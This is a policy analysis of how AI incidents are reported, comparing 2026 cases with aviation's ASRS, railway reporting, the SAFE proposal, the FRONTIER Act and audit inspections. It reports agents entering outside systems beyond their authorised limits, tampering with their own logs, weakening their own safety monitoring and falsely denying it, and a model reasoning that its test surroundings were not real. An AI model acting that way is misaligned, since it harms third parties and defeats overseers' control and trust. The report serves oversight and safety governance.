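Anthropic started looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 past test runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents, in which three different models had entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. The tests took place at Irregular, an outside contractor, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic named Irregular but none of the organisations its models had entered.

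Twenty-two members of Congress then asked Anthropic for the logs and for answers to 17 questions, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Among other things, they asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it didn't include the logs, didn't answer that question and answered most of the others incompletely.

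The dispute over the logs is about verification. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour, and Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Anthropic also classed the incidents as failures of the test set-up, because the models believed the internet they could see was simulated. Its published support for this seems to come from the models' written reasoning, but the first letter cites Anthropic's own research showing that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. One model, Mythos 5, worked out that its plan would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they were not. It is debatable whether the test or the model was at fault, and outsiders can't argue the point on equal terms with Anthropic without the logs.

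Anthropic promised an independent review by METR. Casar had also asked whether the company could confirm there were only three incidents. By 20 October, there were four disclosed cases of Anthropic's models reaching outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to EconoTimes.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had mistakenly submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and used that. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. Another model sent a false tip to the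 Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

In this case the affected parties are named, and the State Department could confirm part of the story from its own records. Again, no law clearly required a report, because an unwanted visa form injures nobody and exposes no private data.

| Incident | From the event until the developer noticed | From then until the public knew |
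|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About a week | One day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations (earliest case) | About three months | A week at most |
| False police tip | About two months | About two weeks |

Except in the Medicare case, the developers took longer to notice an incident than to disclose it once they had noticed it. The deadlines in the state laws start only when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so they would not have shortened the longest delays in the table.

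### OpenAI's 19 published cases

OpenAI has since published accounts of other misbehaviour. By mid-October there were 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The public therefore learned of a typical case months after it happened.

OpenAI's October account of the Medicare breach suggests what the company is willing to publish. It covers the task, the system the model entered, what the model did there, how the company found out and what it has changed since. That is more than California requires in an incident report.

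OpenAI has published less of the supporting evidence. It privately offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", but gave the public only its conclusion that its review had found no sign of access to patients' records. It published more about the Hugging Face incident, in a blog post that quotes the agents' messages and reasoning at length. It named Hugging Face, which had already gone public, but in July did not name the owners of the four outside accounts. Withholding names is defensible, because a victim may not want customers to hear about a break-in, but it also means that nobody outside can confirm what OpenAI reports unless the victim decides to speak.

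Readers cannot tell what share of the real total the 19 cases represent. OpenAI has said it searched billions of runs, but a search finds only what the company has set up its monitoring tools to detect, and the company chooses what to publish. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have identified further incidents allegedly involving agents linked to OpenAI.

Still, the series includes information that a mandatory system might never have made public. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The behaviour comes close to the deception that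 SB 53 covers. If OpenAI had reported it only to California, the law would have kept the report confidential.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a GovAI brief published on 18 September, Zaheed Kara uses the summer's incidents to argue that current rules don't reliably bring such events to light or lead to investigations. The three cases give some idea of how much difference each of his seven recommendations would make.

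| Recommendation | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Would cover the warning signs of May, June and early July | Adds little, since the agent did get in | Would probably cover the visa forms |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | Needed: the agents were taking a test | Needed: an internal research model | Needed: all the models were in testing |
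| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Would extend the review beyond one week in July | Australia ran its own | Would not depend on Anthropic's invitation to METR |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face didn't know until OpenAI told it | Might have alerted the agency in June | Might have alerted the State Department and the police |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents had tampered with logs | Stored records were the only reason OpenAI found out | Stored records again, though outsiders haven't seen them |
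| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Little effect on the first disclosure, which took a day | Might have shortened the four-week wait | Might have produced fuller answers |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share lessons | OpenAI published a plan, which the outside reviewers did not assess | Same company, same plan | Found its own cases after OpenAI disclosed one |

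The last row has the best evidence of the seven. Anthropic found three incidents in its records, which it searched only because a competitor had admitted to something similar. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records after the July breach. One report led to the discoveries at both companies, without any regulator's involvement.

Near-miss reporting might not have helped in the Hugging Face case. The team that saw the message board in May would have had to recognise it as a near miss, and the company says that the message board's significance never reached the leaders who later needed to know. If the duty to report had begun only on 5 July, when staff found that agents controlled the server, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet, leaving no time for a government office to read the report and intervene. A near-miss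 rule would do more good if it also made companies write down who must be told about strange behaviour and who can stop a test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on both.

The second recommendation matters more in Europe than in California. SB 53 doesn't exclude incidents during testing. These cases fell outside it because it requires injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the EU, companies may be able to argue that the research exemption covers these cases.

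Marking agents so that victims can identify them would help with accidents like the visa forms, where the model wasn't hiding, but would be less reliable against agents that were editing their own logs. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection through a server name and a shared account that the agents had carelessly left behind.

Legal protection for candid reports is the most contentious of the seven. Hoefer explains that a report setting out what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to a safety researcher. This concern may have affected the wording of OpenAI's own documents. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post of the same day uses "should". The difference may be accidental, but a lawyer would prefer "could" because it admits less fault. However,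 both companies disclosed a great deal without any protection, and a promise of leniency would have been hard to defend to Australians who had waited almost three months to hear about a break-in at a government agency.

The seven recommendations, as GovAI lists them, do not include a requirement for developers to notify victims promptly. The lack of prompt notice was the main failure in the Medicare case, and a confidential report to an AI regulator in another country would not have informed Services Australia.

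### OpenAI, Senator Wiener and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for SB 53 to be strengthened, in a request published on 21 August. It wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, the proposal would define a serious incident as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

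That would cover the Hugging Face breach and, since the agent took files that were not public, probably the Medicare one. It would probably also cover Anthropic's three organisations, if the models reached anything confidential there. It wouldn't cover the visa applications or the police tip, because those models used public forms. Nor would it cover agents that took over OpenAI's own servers without touching anyone else's, so the company would not have had to disclose the warning signs of May and June.

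State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for the gap. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower law. Pho reports that Wiener thinks the governor should have gone with the original draft. Newsom's office announced further steps on mandatory safety standards in November, but the definition of a critical safety incident still excludes the Hugging Face breach.

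In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Unlike under SB 53, three of the four kinds of incident would be reportable even if they caused no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to provoke it, and loss of control.

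The Hugging Face breach would very likely have qualified, although the bill doesn't specify whether a model that escapes a test environment is out of control. OpenAI had the Medicare breach on record by 12 August, so its report would have been due by about 15 August, almost four weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to American officials, and Australia would have depended on them to pass it on.

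The bill shares some of SB 53's weaknesses. It prescribes little about what a report must contain and gives the department no power to demand documents, so officials would again have to rely on what the company chose to write. It would also override state laws on incident reporting, including California's and New York's, and it does not protect whistleblowers. However, it would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

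The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Senators have also been considering a proposal that would require companies to show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harm.

### The White House demand and the October practices

The executive branch has acted faster, but with less legal force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. "Immediately" doesn't specify when the time for disclosure begins. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police within weeks of noticing the false tip, but the police counted from the tip itself and complained of a delay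 of about two months.

In mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies (the standards body NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) issued voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

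These practices include the definition that SB 53 lacks. A "control incident" happens when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. An event doesn't count if an outside attacker was the main cause, for example by giving the agent hidden instructions.

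By this standard, OpenAI had a reportable incident in late May, when its agents were using a server as a message board and accessing the internet against the rules. The Medicare breach and the visa forms also meet the standard. The break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations are harder to classify, because the models had been told to attack a target and, by Anthropic's account, mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. A company that wanted to avoid reporting other break-ins could describe them in the same way.

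The practices also call for much more evidence than the state laws do. Companies should keep logs that agents can't alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. If OpenAI had followed that last step in early July, it would have had to understand the message board before it resumed testing on the 7th.

According to Hoefer, the government was still building the system in early November. The practices remain voluntary. A company can share an incident or near miss with the three agencies without telling the public or the people whose systems its model entered.

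## Aviation's confidential reporting system and the SAFE proposal for AI

American aviation has been unusually good at getting people to report their own mistakes voluntarily. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians, drone crews and others. In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for incidents involving AI agents, and cited ASRS as a precedent.

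ASRS was created after a crash that one airline could have helped another to avoid. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead.

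### From the cockpit to a public database

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While flying in California, Accascina clipped the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. The controller had said to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. The error had no consequences, but the same mix-up could happen to another pilot in heavier traffic.

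A pilot in this position sends NASA a form with an account of what happened and a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. NASA can't suspend a licence and has no commercial interest in who was at fault. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, first look for hazards that need urgent action. If the report describes a misleading runway sign, for example, they can alert the people responsible for it without saying who reported it.

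An analyst may also phone the pilot with questions. In a case like Accascina's, the analyst might ask exactly which words came through, or whether calls often overlapped on that frequency. The analyst can call only because NASA still has the pilot's name, which makes the report confidential at this stage rather than anonymous.

Once the analysts have what they need, NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy, so it can no longer look up who wrote the report. Analysts also remove or blur other identifying details. The public version gives the month but not the day, and a six-hour block instead of the exact time. De-identified reports can then go into a database that anyone can search, and some of the most instructive appear in a monthly bulletin called CALLBACK.

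### What the stamped strip is worth

The strip is the pilot's proof of filing. Suppose the controller had reported the intrusion and the FAA had opened a case. The FAA doesn't use reports filed with NASA, as CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains, so it would have to prove the violation from other evidence, such as radar recordings. If it succeeded, the violation would go on the pilot's record, but the pilot could show the strip and avoid the fine or suspension.

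The FAA grants this waiver only if the pilot filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it, and had no other violation on record in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, so a pilot who knowingly flew through closed airspace would not qualify. The pilot's conduct must not have shown a lack of competence to fly. Crimes and accidents are not protected, and NASA passes reports of them to investigators with the author's name attached.

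TinyFish (2026), comparing ASRS and SAFE, notes that each part of ASRS removes a particular reason for keeping quiet. Pilots who distrust the regulator can write to NASA, those who fear exposure get the identification strip back, and those who fear a fine get the waiver.

The waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline its pilot and an injured passenger can still sue. In several other programmes, the airline also agrees not to punish the person who reports. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for aviation workers, including dispatchers, flight attendants, technicians and the FAA's own staff.

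### Two million reports

By its 50th anniversary in April 2026, ASRS had collected more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA was generally receiving over 10,000 a month. According to TinyFish, nobody has ever compromised the identity of a person who filed a report.

These figures are good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. Flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft, training and warning equipment. The database also can't show how common a hazard is, because pilots who expect a penalty have an extra reason to report, and those who never noticed their mistake don't report it.

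A fuller count needs several sources. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that others had also filed. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach similarly benefited from having both the victim's and the developer's records.

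ASRS also depends on continued government support. When NASA invited comments on the programme in 2025, some pilots worried about cuts, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* from AOPA, the pilots' association. AOPA passed on an assurance that the review was routine.

### Why most railways stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration began testing a similar system for trains in 2007. In the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), railway workers send reports to NASA, which removes the identifying details. A team from the railway, its unions and the government then studies each report and suggests remedies.

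By early 2023, only 23 of about 800 American railways had joined. These included Amtrak and several commuter railways but none of the largest freight companies, which employ most of the industry's workers.

The main obstacle was discipline by employers. A railway worker who makes a mistake usually has more to fear from the employer than from the government, so the employer also has to promise not to punish the worker. The FAA could protect every American pilot by limiting its own penalties, but C3RS needs a separate agreement with each railway and its unions, and a railway that dislikes the terms can stay out.

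This became a national issue in February 2023, when a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, the largest freight railways promised to join C3RS, but their talks with the unions stalled. The companies wanted to discipline workers who kept making the same mistake. They also worried that workers would file reports to escape punishment for things the company already knew about. The unions thought exceptions like these would discourage reporting. In early 2024, Norfolk Southern agreed to a trial for about 1,000 workers, and BNSF later enrolled its dispatchers.

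The companies' concern about repeated mistakes was reasonable, since the FAA also denies its waiver to pilots with a recent violation. But a system that each employer can refuse will probably miss many of the workplaces where staff are most afraid to speak up.

### What SAFE would require

SAFE has the same weakness, because each company would decide whether to join. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group formed on 27 July 2026 to develop shared security tools for AI, produced the draft. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published it as a request for comments on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote much of it, according to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

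Membership would be open to AI developers, companies that use their models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system got into another organisation's systems without authorisation or breached confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any agent that kept probing a live system after its operator began to suspect it had no permission to be there. California's law, by contrast, did not cover even the Hugging Face breach.

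The draft also addresses the defence Anthropic had just used for its models' attacks on three organisations. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a belief that the environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report.

After an incident, a member would have to keep the evidence an investigator needs to reconstruct it. California has no comparable requirement. TinyFish counts nine categories of evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its calls to outside tools, its permissions and the points at which a person approved an action. Axios also lists the credentials involved.

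Some companies already record much of this. Uber gave the alliance a system that reconstructs the full chain of events behind an agent's actions, and runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Whoever holds the evidence would have to guard it well, because an archive of attack methods and working credentials would be valuable to attackers.

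The draft's deadlines run from the first warning to an update on repairs after 90 days. The Medicare breach gives an idea of their effect. OpenAI's security team had written up that incident by 12 August. If the deadlines had applied to OpenAI and run from that date, the timetable would have looked like this:

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Date for the Medicare breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
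| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | On or soon after 12 August | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of data | 72 hours | 15 August, if it applied | Nobody has reported evidence that the agent reached patients' records |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 18 August | No such channel existed |
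| Publish a preliminary report | 30 days, where appropriate | 11 September | Australia's prime minister announced the breach on 24 September |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 10 November | OpenAI had described its changes by 20 October |

The first deadline would have made the most difference, because Australia could have closed the hole about four weeks sooner. The 30-day deadline might have achieved less. Cybersecurity Dive reports that publication would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company could probably cite one of these constraints in most serious cases.

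SAFE would analyse the confidential reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. It could publish tests for other companies to run, rules for detecting particular kinds of misbehaviour, recommended settings and advice on responding to incidents. The Linux Foundation says SAFE is meant for learning and would not assign blame or enforce rules.

Such guidance could fill a gap. A software company that discovers a flaw usually gives it an identifying number and issues a patch. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), points out that this doesn't work for an agent that finds and uses access it shouldn't have. The fault is in the model's behaviour, which varies from run to run, so there may be nothing to patch. Australia's slow response to OpenAI's email about the Medicare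 breach shows how hard the older channel is to use.

Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. When an agent probes a barrier but fails to get past it, other companies with similar agents learn what to watch for only if the company running it tells them.

### Who would run it

NVIDIA started the Open Secure AI Alliance, which raised the question of whether a single chipmaker would control what everyone else reported. The Linux Foundation's announcement called for governance that represented the whole industry and gave no vendor control over the findings. On 2 September the alliance moved to the foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, thought the move should make companies more willing to contribute. According to Virtualization Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the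 foundation was already a founding partner, so the move formalised a role it had begun to play.

The Linux Foundation is a more neutral host than NVIDIA, but it is less independent than NASA. Technology companies fund it through their memberships, and SAFE's members would include companies that had incidents, sold the tools involved or competed with whoever was reporting. NASA has no such ties to pilots or airlines.

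After its move, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Nobody appears to have announced a final version or a first report since then. In August the alliance had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, and Amazon and Microsoft had contributed software. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, even though incidents at two of them had prompted the proposal. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but that is less encouraging because the companies with the most to report are outside the group.

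### Confidential reports and exposed users

Accascina supports SAFE but also makes the best criticism of it. The draft would allow a lesson to stay private for safety reasons, and Accascina asks whose safety this would protect. Keeping the lesson private would benefit the company whose system failed, but might leave its users exposed to the same failure.

Suppose a bank's AI agent misreads a routine instruction as permission to switch off its own monitoring. The bank reports this to SAFE, and several members discover that their agents do the same. A hospital that uses the same model but doesn't belong to SAFE hears nothing until the guidance comes out. The duty to notify affected organisations might not help, because nothing has happened at the hospital yet.

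There can be good reasons to delay publication. If the report described an easy way to take over an agent, publishing it before developers had a defence would put the hospital in more danger. Software companies deal with this by agreeing on a publication date, which gives them time to fix a flaw and a reason to hurry. Delay is harder to justify when the failure is accidental and no attacker could exploit it, because a hospital that knew about it could protect itself by changing a setting or having a person watch the agent.

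Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public by default. Any exception would be narrow and temporary, with a written reason that others could review. Embarrassment and commercial inconvenience wouldn't be valid reasons. The company could correct mistakes and point out concrete dangers, but it wouldn't have the final say on whether publication was safe. ASRS does something similar, since any pilot can read the database and CALLBACK without working for a participating airline.

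Accascina also wants public bodies from outside the main AI markets to help define what counts as an incident. The precedent is the internet's system of names and addresses, which the United States began handing to a private organisation in 1998. Arguments about that organisation's international legitimacy lasted until 2016. A similar delay would matter for SAFE because the founding members would already have chosen the incident categories, and other people's data would have to fit them. Accascina isn't asking for governments to have a veto or access to the confidential reports.

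Companies, by contrast, complain that SAFE would expose them too much. The proposal offers no safe harbour (a legal promise that reporting will not lead to punishment). TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". If a company carefully preserved its logs, a victim's lawyer could therefore demand them in court as evidence.

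The lack of legal protection is a real deterrent, but the comparison with pilots exaggerates it, because ASRS doesn't protect pilots from lawsuits either. The threat of legal action can also give companies a reason to keep records, since courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects to be sued. The lack of protection probably matters most for near misses, which a company could otherwise keep entirely to itself.

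### The flight recorder comparison

Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's ASRS, and compared the software that surrounds an agent and observes its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. This conflates two parts of aviation safety. ASRS relies mainly on what people remember and are willing to write down. Flight recorders matter most after crashes, when government investigators can legally seize them and no pilot gets a waiver for reporting the accident. The Linux Foundation also conflates them when it describes ASRS as a system for analysing accidents.

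The distinction affects how far SAFE can be trusted. Accident investigators can read an airline's recorder without its permission, and they decide which parts matter. Under SAFE, the company would hold the recorder and choose what to send. The recorder would also be useful only if the agent couldn't reach it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents tampered with their own logs.

### Sharing among six developers

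The leading developers missing from SAFE already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Six of them have taken part in a pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

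The agreement covers three categories of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities of models, including helping with biological weapons, hacking and acting on their own. A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security. For instance, it could train a model to resist a jailbreak that a rival had discovered, but couldn't use that information to make a more capable product. The Forum also had to design the exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

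The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Its brief gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders can't judge the claim. They also can't tell which company shared what, or whether any member withheld something important.

The brief came out on 12 May 2026, shortly before staff at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages on a shared server. In it, the Forum argues that near misses and other early warnings mostly belong in voluntary channels. It says broad legal duties would flood officials with trivial reports, and that companies would share less with rivals if sharing a fact could trigger a duty to report it to the government.

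Those concerns are reasonable, though the members also have an interest in light regulation. But the summer's events cast doubt on the Forum's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the exchange, yet Anthropic began searching its records for rogue agents only after OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI sent a private warning in May or June, it evidently didn't prompt such a search. More likely OpenAI sent none, because the people who saw the message board didn't understand what it meant and so didn't realise there was anything to share.

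Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a wider arrangement in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). Developers would report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts, in detail that depended on the recipient. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, a government might receive the company's name and full logs. Other developers would need to know how the agents escaped, and outside experts might get enough of the agents' reasoning to study why they did it.

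This tiered disclosure would correct a weakness in both the Forum's exchange and SAFE, because officials would routinely receive the evidence. It would also let a company protect trade secrets from rivals without hiding them from everybody. But if the company decides which facts go to which audience, it can put an embarrassing fact in the most restricted tier. Users would then depend on officials to notice and say so, and Europe's confidentiality rules show that officials may not be free to speak.

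### Pilots and AI companies

ASRS has succeeded mostly because the FAA, a government agency, waives penalties in exchange for information from individual pilots. SAFE would take its reports mainly from companies, which would change both sides of this exchange.

A pilot's eyewitness account can reach NASA within days, whereas a company's report has to draw on several teams and will usually pass through its lawyers, who may soften the engineers' views. Forgiveness also creates a sharper conflict between learning and accountability when it applies to a developer. If a pilot is spared a suspension, the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA still have strong reasons to prevent the next mistake. Sparing a developer would remove pressure from the organisation that chose how to test the model and how closely to monitor it.

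For this reason, the FAA has a separate programme for companies, in which an airline that finds it has broken a rule can tell the FAA before the FAA finds out another way. The FAA normally closes the case without a fine if the violation was inadvertent, the airline stopped it immediately, and the FAA accepts its plan for a lasting fix. The FAA knows which airline reported the violation and can check the fix. This is a better model for AI developers than ASRS. However, the United States has no AI regulator that could offer developers the same terms, and an offer to waive penalties is no use for incidents that the law doesn't penalise.

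Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's essay, raised another difference between aviation and AI. Controllers and military radar operators can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, so a pilot who files a report is often getting ahead of an accusation. An AI developer may be the only one that knows what its agent did, and OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach in its own records until August. A company that expected never to be caught would have little reason to report, even if promised generous immunity. Accascina agreed, but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. Better ways for victims to identify an agent would probably do more to encourage reporting, because staying silent would be riskier.

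De-identification would also protect AI developers less well than pilots, because there are so few developers. A pilot's report is one of more than 100,000 filed each year, from a workforce of hundreds of thousands. De-identified reports about frontier models would come from a handful of companies, and readers could often work out which one was involved, as they could from California's yearly totals. SAFE's broader membership would make a bank or a retailer quite hard to identify, but it would do little to conceal the developer of an unreleased model that had attacked other companies for a week.

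Rivalry makes that exposure more damaging. Airlines compete too, and United's private warning in 1974 shows that they didn't always share what they knew. But an airline can't learn how to outdo a competitor from a report that two radio calls overlapped. An AI developer might learn from the logs of a competitor's rogue agent how capable an unreleased model is, what tasks the competitor is training it on and how it scores them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its heavy redactions in METR's autumn assessment. A neutral recipient would ease this worry more than an alliance of other technology companies could. In that respect, the federal agencies that published voluntary practices in October are closer to NASA's position than SAFE is.

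ASRS's method might suit individual AI researchers better than their employers. If an engineer at OpenAI had been uneasy about the agents' message board in May, an outside analyst could have taken a confidential report, phoned the engineer back to ask whether the agents had reached the internet, and warned the company's leaders without naming the engineer. Neither SAFE nor the Forum's exchange centres on a channel like this, though SAFE would admit independent researchers.

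An AI engineer's position is more like a railway worker's than a pilot's. The engineer fears the employer, so a government can't remove the danger just by waiving its own penalties. Railway unions could negotiate protection with the railways, though they often failed, and pilots' unions are parties to many of the airline agreements. Researchers at the leading AI companies generally have no union to negotiate for them. Someone on a team of six might also be easy to identify from the report alone.

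Legislators could provide the protection that the railways were slow to grant. California already bars retaliation against some safety staff who go to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it could extend this protection to anyone at a developer who files a report with an independent, non-regulatory body. Companies could not opt out. They would still have to report serious incidents under their own names to an authority that could demand the logs.

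## Inspection reports on audit firms

When an accounting firm does a poor audit of a listed American company, the regulator names the firm and describes the mistake but doesn't name the company. This protects the client, which may have done nothing wrong, whereas aviation's confidential system protects the person who made the error.

The regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the Board and approves its budget. The act requires the Board to inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. The Board inspects six firms annually, including the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC), whose clients account for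 about 80% of the value of listed companies.

### Issuer A

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers inspectors' reviews of parts of 64 audits. The inspectors chose 48 mainly because the risk of error looked high, 12 at random, and four to examine particular topics, such as work sent to offshore centres. In three of the 64, they concluded that Deloitte had signed its opinion without enough evidence.

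One of the three clients appears only as "Issuer A – Consumer Staples", a sector that includes food, drink and household goods. Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some of Issuer A's business units. It had also checked too small a sample of one unit's revenue. The Board cites the paragraph of the auditing standard that Deloitte broke, so other auditors can learn from the case and companies can consider it when choosing an auditor.

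Hiding the client's name is reasonable because its accounts may be correct even if the audit was bad. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures but not the client's books, so they often can't tell whether a bad audit missed anything. Naming Issuer A could lower the share price of a company that had done nothing wrong. Deloitte also has enough clients that identifying one only by a letter and a sector conceals it fairly well, whereas a state's yearly total for a handful of AI developers doesn't conceal them as well.

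Issuer A's shareholders have the most reason to know about the failure, but they can't find out about it from the report. Deloitte is free to tell the company's directors, though they may have to ask. At an event in May 2026, one speaker complained of having to request inspection reports and suggested that firms should have to give them to clients' audit committees every year. Demetrios Logothetis, the Board's chairman, welcomed the idea, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB Chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*.

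### Secrecy with a deadline

A firm's quality controls are its systems for preventing bad audits, such as supervision, training and checks on whether staff own shares in clients. The Board puts criticisms of these controls in Part II of its report, which it leaves out of the public version. If the firm fixes the problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date, the law keeps the criticisms secret permanently.

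PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains how the Board decides whether to publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls. The firm has 12 months to make changes, which it discusses with the Board's staff. If the Board then finds the firm's effort inadequate, the firm can ask the SEC to review that decision in private. The Board publishes the original criticism if the firm doesn't ask for a review or the SEC doesn't object.

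This gives a firm a strong reason to fix weaknesses, because it can then keep the criticism from being published. But the public never learns about weaknesses that the firm fixed in time, even if they had already affected many audits. Readers of a new report can't tell whether the Board has withheld criticisms from it. If the Board later publishes one, they learn that the firm did too little in those 12 months, but not whether it has fixed the problem since.

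### Deloitte's unreported investments

Auditors are supposed to be financially independent of the companies they audit. Deloitte therefore requires its staff to report their investments and certify twice a year that they have followed its rules, and it audits a sample of staff. An internal audit for the year to 31 December 2020 found that 20% of partners and principals, and 33% of managing directors and managers, had failed to report financial relationships. The Board's inspectors concluded in their 2021 inspection that Deloitte's system did not give reasonable assurance of independence.

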